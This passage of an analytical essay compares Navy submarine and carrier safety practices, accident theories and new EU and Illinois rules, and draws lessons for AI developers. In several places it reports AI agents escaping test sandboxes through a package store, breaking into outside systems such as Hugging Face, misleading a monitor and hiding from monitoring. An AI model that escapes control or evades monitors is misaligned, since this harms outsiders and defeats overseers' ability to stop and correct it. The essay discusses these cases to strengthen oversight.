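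The company also needs to know how much its monitor misses. It can stage violations and measure what share the monitor catches, or it can have reviewers search the same records separately and compare the results. Suppose OpenAI's monitor finds 40 incidents and outside reviewers find 20, of which 16 are also on OpenAI's list. The monitor caught 80% of the incidents the reviewers found, so its 40 are probably about 80% of the true total, which would be 50. If only 4 overlapped, the estimated total would be 200. The estimate is too low if the monitor and the reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of incident.

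California is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. Punishing developers simply for the number of incidents they find would discourage them from looking. Penalties for late notification, or for incidents that outsiders find first, would give them a better reason to search their records.

Outside researchers may soon be able to check some of the numbers. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme giving four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material to protect security or intellectual property. An estimate from those records would apply to the rest of OpenAI's work only if the chosen periods were typical.

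## Submarines and aircraft carriers: dangerous work with few accidents

Robinson wanted AI developers to learn from fields where a mistake could kill many people but rarely does. Two of the best-documented examples are the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, which both operate under heavy pressure to be ready on time. Researchers call an organisation "high-reliability" if it does hazardous, complex work with far fewer accidents than expected.

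The Navy's submarines did not always fit that description. On 10 April 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by the officer responsible for the technical rules of submarine safety, gives the Navy's best explanation. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but only as far as they could without delaying the ship. They found 14% of these joints below standard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in total. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

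### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months of losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a volunteer team that studied newly declassified records concluded that such a programme could have prevented the loss.

SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Drawings mark every part of the submarine that matters for these two aims, and SUBSAFE's rules apply to those parts.

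Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which means records such as weld forms and pressure-test results, signed by the people who did the work. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy can't certify a submarine without these records, no matter how skilled the workers are or how good their work is.

Under SUBSAFE, a technical authority sets the standards, a programme manager handles cost and schedule, and a safety office carries out audits. When the programme manager presents the evidence for a submarine, any of the three can stop the process until a problem is resolved. Only the technical authority can grant waivers. At NASA, by contrast, Lawrence Mulloy managed the shuttle's boosters and could also waive the constraint on launching them.

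A submarine's certification must remain valid after later repairs. Anyone who works on a part inside the boundary must therefore follow a procedure called re-entry control, in which the people who authorise, perform and test the work all sign for it. The Navy also audits shipyards, contractors and its own headquarters, and requires staff to attend yearly training, where they hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

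### What the loss record shows

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. In the next 40 years, up to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Sullivan thought SUBSAFE would not have saved Scorpion anyway, but NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, says the cause of the sinking is unknown.

This comparison flatters SUBSAFE somewhat. Thirteen of the 16 losses happened before the end of the Second World War. The loss of Thresher also raises the earlier rate, because the Navy started the programme in response to it. If losses happen at random and the expected number is m, the chance of seeing one or none is e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m). The result depends heavily on which earlier losses count:

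| Earlier losses counted | Expected losses over the next 40 years | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, from 1915 to 1963 | 13 | About 1 in 40,000 |
| The three after the war | 7 | About 1 in 100 |
| The two after the war, without Thresher | 5 | About 1 in 20 |

Submarines probably became safer, since even the most cautious version of the calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation. But the calculation can't separate the effect of SUBSAFE from the effects of other changes in the period, such as better equipment and a different number of submarines.

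The record also counts only submarines that sank. In 2001, USS Greeneville surfaced underneath a Japanese fisheries training ship and killed nine people. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, reports that two crew members did not question their commander's actions, although their jobs required them to. SUBSAFE was never meant to prevent collisions, and a narrow programme like it can succeed completely while other dangers remain.

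The best evidence for SUBSAFE comes from a time when it was failing. In 1984, the Navy ordered a thorough review of the programme, and the next year it made the safety office independent. Audits found lapses inside the programme's boundary, and several certified parts broke down. A group of senior engineers found complacency "fostered by past success", with staff beginning to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. This is close to what Vaughan described at NASA, but the Navy found it without first losing a certified submarine, although the loss of Challenger made the review more urgent.

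NASA knew about SUBSAFE too. NASA and the Navy began comparing their practices in August 2002 and produced an interim report that December. Forty Navy staff visited the Kennedy Space Center in January 2003, about two weeks before the space shuttle Columbia broke up. A few months was too little time to change NASA, but having a description of good practice evidently did not protect it.

### Who can stop a flight deck

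According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, a political scientist, a psychologist and a physicist from the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents in 1984. They spent long periods on two aircraft carriers and described what they saw in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987).

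Rochlin and colleagues came to think that high crew turnover helped keep aircraft carriers safe, because everyone was always teaching or learning, and newcomers questioned routines that a settled crew might have stopped noticing. Almost the entire crew changed every 40 months, and many sailors were about 20 years old, which had seemed likely to make a carrier less safe.

The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority, and the duty, to suspend flying immediately if something looked dangerous. Superiors might later criticise the sailor's judgement, but they did not punish anyone for being wrong, and often publicly praised those who were right. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing and negotiating, and seldom needed an order from above. Later writers on high reliability turned this into a general principle that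 decisions should go to whoever has the relevant information and training.

Crews also checked each other constantly. When a plane lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable, and sailors must set the machinery behind the cable for that plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people listened as the crew called out the settings. Crews on USS Enterprise had made about a million settings by April 1987, and the ship's records showed no aircraft lost because of a setting error.

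That record is less remarkable than it looks. Rochlin and colleagues estimated from the recollections of experienced staff that about one setting in a million across the fleet went seriously wrong. At that rate, a ship would have a 37% chance of making a million settings without a serious error. Crews also did not document the errors they corrected in time. The study describes protection from punishment for stopping operations, but not a wider system for reporting mistakes.

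Production pressure also affected carriers. One ship's preparation was cut by two weeks to save money, so it had to finish its training during a difficult exercise, which visibly raised the risks. The researchers warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit it wasn't ready.

Flight Safety Australia reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 but only seven in 2015. New technology must explain part of this drop, since carriers gained angled decks, better landing lights and radar control. The Berkeley group chose organisations that were already safe and did not compare them with similar unsafe ones, so it could not show which practices made them safe. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the group studied particular units, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole carrier.

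### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that certain systems will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them. Such systems meet two conditions:

- **Complex interaction:** parts of the system affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't see at the time.
- **Tight coupling:** each step follows quickly from the last, so there is little time or slack in which to stop a failure from spreading.

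Perrow called these accidents "normal" because their possibility is part of the system's design, not because they are frequent. He also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to deal with surprises, while tight coupling requires them to follow exact instructions from the centre. The carrier studies challenge this argument, because crews switched between a strict hierarchy and a much flatter way of working as circumstances required.

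The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, some of which safety measures had helped to cause, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the Berkeley group. In January 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It was there to give commanders a second way of knowing whether the Soviet Union had attacked the radar. If the plane had hit the base and its bombs had gone off, commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

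Sagan also doubted that organisations learn well from such events, because people who report their own near misses risk being blamed.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that both sides think accidents arise from complexity. They disagree mainly about whether a new safeguard reduces the danger or just makes the system more complex. Suppose a system has a 1% risk of disaster a year and a new safeguard removes half of it. The system becomes safer if the safeguard adds a new risk of 0.3%, but more dangerous if it adds one of 0.6%. OpenAI's package store could serve as an example for Perrow's argument, since it was a precaution that the agents used to get out.

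Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow's supporters can explain a dangerous system's good record by saying that its accident has not happened yet. If a reliable organisation has an accident, its admirers can say that it had stopped being reliable, as APSF did when it wrote that Greeneville's culture changed "in a matter of hours". The two sides also partly answer different questions, one about how rare accidents are and the other about whether one will eventually happen. Even if a serious error occurs only once in a million operations, a fleet that carries out millions should still expect one.

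The engineer Nancy Leveson takes a third position, which Kroll and colleagues share. A control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep that model up to date. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity. OpenAI did something like this in the autumn when it gave AI models in training a stored copy of the web instead of a live connection.

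Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. The first of her lessons listed in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". An agent that never gives up on a task is highly reliable in one sense, but that persistence helped make OpenAI's tests dangerous.

Perrow's theory does not excuse the AI incidents of July 2026. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that anyone applying the theory to a particular use of AI must explain which interactions matter. OpenAI's test was complex, with hundreds of agents exchanging messages through a service that was supposed to supply software. But it was not tightly coupled before the escape, because staff had two weeks after the June alert to halt it. Perrow himself classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled. Coupling tightens once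 agents are inside other people's systems, where they can do damage within hours that their developer can't easily undo.

### What AI developers could copy

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argued early on that AI developers should adopt the practices of high-reliability organisations, but warned that these are "not a panacea". Researchers still disagree about how far AI differs from older technologies. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too novel for established safety methods. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want to borrow many of those methods, but argue that the opacity of AI models is an obstacle to firm guarantees. Both can be right, because an organisation developing a new kind of product may still have familiar habits.

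AI developers could easily copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope. Before a dangerous test, a developer could certify only that agents can't reach anything outside the test environment and that staff can stop every run within minutes. The developer wouldn't first have to decide what makes a model safe.

The Navy's standard of evidence would suit the first claim reasonably well. Someone would try every route from the test machines to the internet and sign a record of the result. In one of Anthropic's outside tests, trying to open one web page would have exposed the mistake. The standard would be very hard to apply to a model's behaviour. According to Touzet and colleagues, SUBSAFE does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. But much of what developers know about a model is how often it misbehaved in tests, and they have no blueprint to predict what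 it will do elsewhere.

A sandbox is also harder to certify than a hull, because each new model may be better than the last at finding software flaws, while the water pressure at a given depth stays the same. A developer would therefore need something like re-entry control, with certification lapsing whenever the model or the environment changes. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed more than a working rebuilt package store to resume its hacking tests on 7 July. Named people would have had to sign for evidence that the repair had restored the isolation.

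Authority to refuse is easy to write into a policy, but its independence depends on who holds it. In the Navy, the people who can say no are not responsible for the schedule. Under OpenAI's September proposal, the chief scientist, who has research goals to meet, is one of the people who can veto a training run. The proposal also relies on dissenting reports, but Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or when colleagues saw it as a formality. Critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

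The right to stop work should be easier to grant in AI testing than on a carrier, where a plane may be running out of fuel while it waits to land. Granting it depends mainly on whether managers will accept the delay. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation must agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, "rather than relitigating the issue each time".

The software industry already does this for ordinary breakdowns, through what it calls site reliability engineering. Managers decide in advance how much failure a service may have. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up this "error budget", engineers can delay new features. Senior managers can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An AI developer could set a similar budget for attempts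 to leave a sandbox. However, reliability engineering works partly because a company loses its own customers when its service breaks down, whereas much of the harm from an escape falls on outsiders.

Cross-checking needs more adaptation because several AI monitors may all make the same mistake, whereas a dozen sailors listening to the same radio channel may each notice something different. Shared mistakes are especially likely if the monitors rely on the same misleading account of what a model is doing. Anthropic's monitor relied on a misleading account in the Mythos 5 incident. To provide useful redundancy, checks would need to draw on different evidence, such as a model's reasoning, its actions and the network traffic.

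The pace of change is a greater obstacle. Carrier crews learned to handle jets and angled decks over years, and Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy's written guidelines as a "book of historical errors". In AI, such guidelines soon become outdated, as AISI found when it kept the internet access it had judged acceptable for earlier models. Developers could still prepare as a carrier crew does before going to sea. The crew spends weeks handling single aircraft before gradually working up to crowded decks. A developer could start with one closely watched agent and add more only after checking the results, though outside evaluators such as Irregular often lack the time to do this.

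The Navy also has advantages that no AI developer can create for itself. Designers and senior managers routinely go along on sea trials, so they have a personal stake in the quality of the welds. The Navy writes the same SUBSAFE requirements into its contracts with every shipyard, so a yard can't gain an advantage by delivering an uncertified submarine sooner. A careful AI developer can copy the Navy's paperwork, but it can't impose the same rules on its rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists control by technology companies among the obstacles to borrowing from nuclear regulation, alongside opaque models, unclear safety goals and sensitive information.

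### Rules from outside

Governments have begun to set common rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional, and companies may show in other ways that they meet the law. The European Commission says that the chapter on safety and security applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

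Under that chapter, companies should promote a "healthy risk culture". The text, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives examples: staff can challenge decisions about risk, anonymous surveys find that they are comfortable raising concerns, managers act on internal reports, and companies do not retaliate against people who tell the authorities about serious risks. These are indicators, not firm requirements. They share the weakness of all safety-culture surveys, which is that staff may feel free to speak but not know about a hazard. The rule on retaliation also does not clearly protect an employee who shares information with an outside evaluator such as METR.

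Under the code, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, much as the Navy separates safety from schedule. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and the report must include any pattern of near misses that their monitoring has found.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would push developers towards safer practices. The early record is not encouraging, as OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025, well before their models broke into other organisations' systems. But the Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until 2 August 2026, so these cases show only that signing was not enough to prevent break-ins. Comparing signatories with non-signatories also reveals little, because Google signed and Meta refused,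 yet both had cases in the tests run by Irregular.

Illinois has gone further, becoming the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, five days before agents broke into Hugging Face. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must pay for a yearly audit by a firm that has no financial interest in them, and the fee can't depend on the result. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report problems, with monthly updates on what the company has done. The audits have not begun, so there is no evidence yet of what they achieve.

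Two features of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* would have mattered in 2026. A developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, even if it never plans to sell the model. It must also report incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm must generally reach catastrophic scale, such as $1 billion in damage, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have qualified.

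Fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, where a precaution would cost $20 million in delay, even the larger fine would not change a purely financial decision. An audit could matter more than the fine, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which customers and investors can read.

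Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The Navy, by contrast, writes the requirements that its shipyards must meet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. Its evidence is Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. All three are failures, so they can't show how often the same processes prevent catastrophes. The SUBSAFE review of the 1980s suggests that auditors can find drift if they look at how people work as well as at their records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends this for AI and says auditors should ask whether a company actively looks for hidden faults. It also warns that few organisations are qualified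 to do this work, though it expects demand to produce more.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to admit embedded evaluators, who could see more than an annual auditor. The Navy has long had a similar arrangement, assigning a supervising authority to each contractor to monitor its work. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood have already used their access as outside reviewers to find ways for agents to hide from monitoring. This is evidence that outsiders can find faults, but not yet that their presence makes accidents rarer. The Navy's supervisors must also formally state that the work complies before the Navy will certify a submarine. Neither developer has promised its evaluators that power, and METR can only report what it finds.
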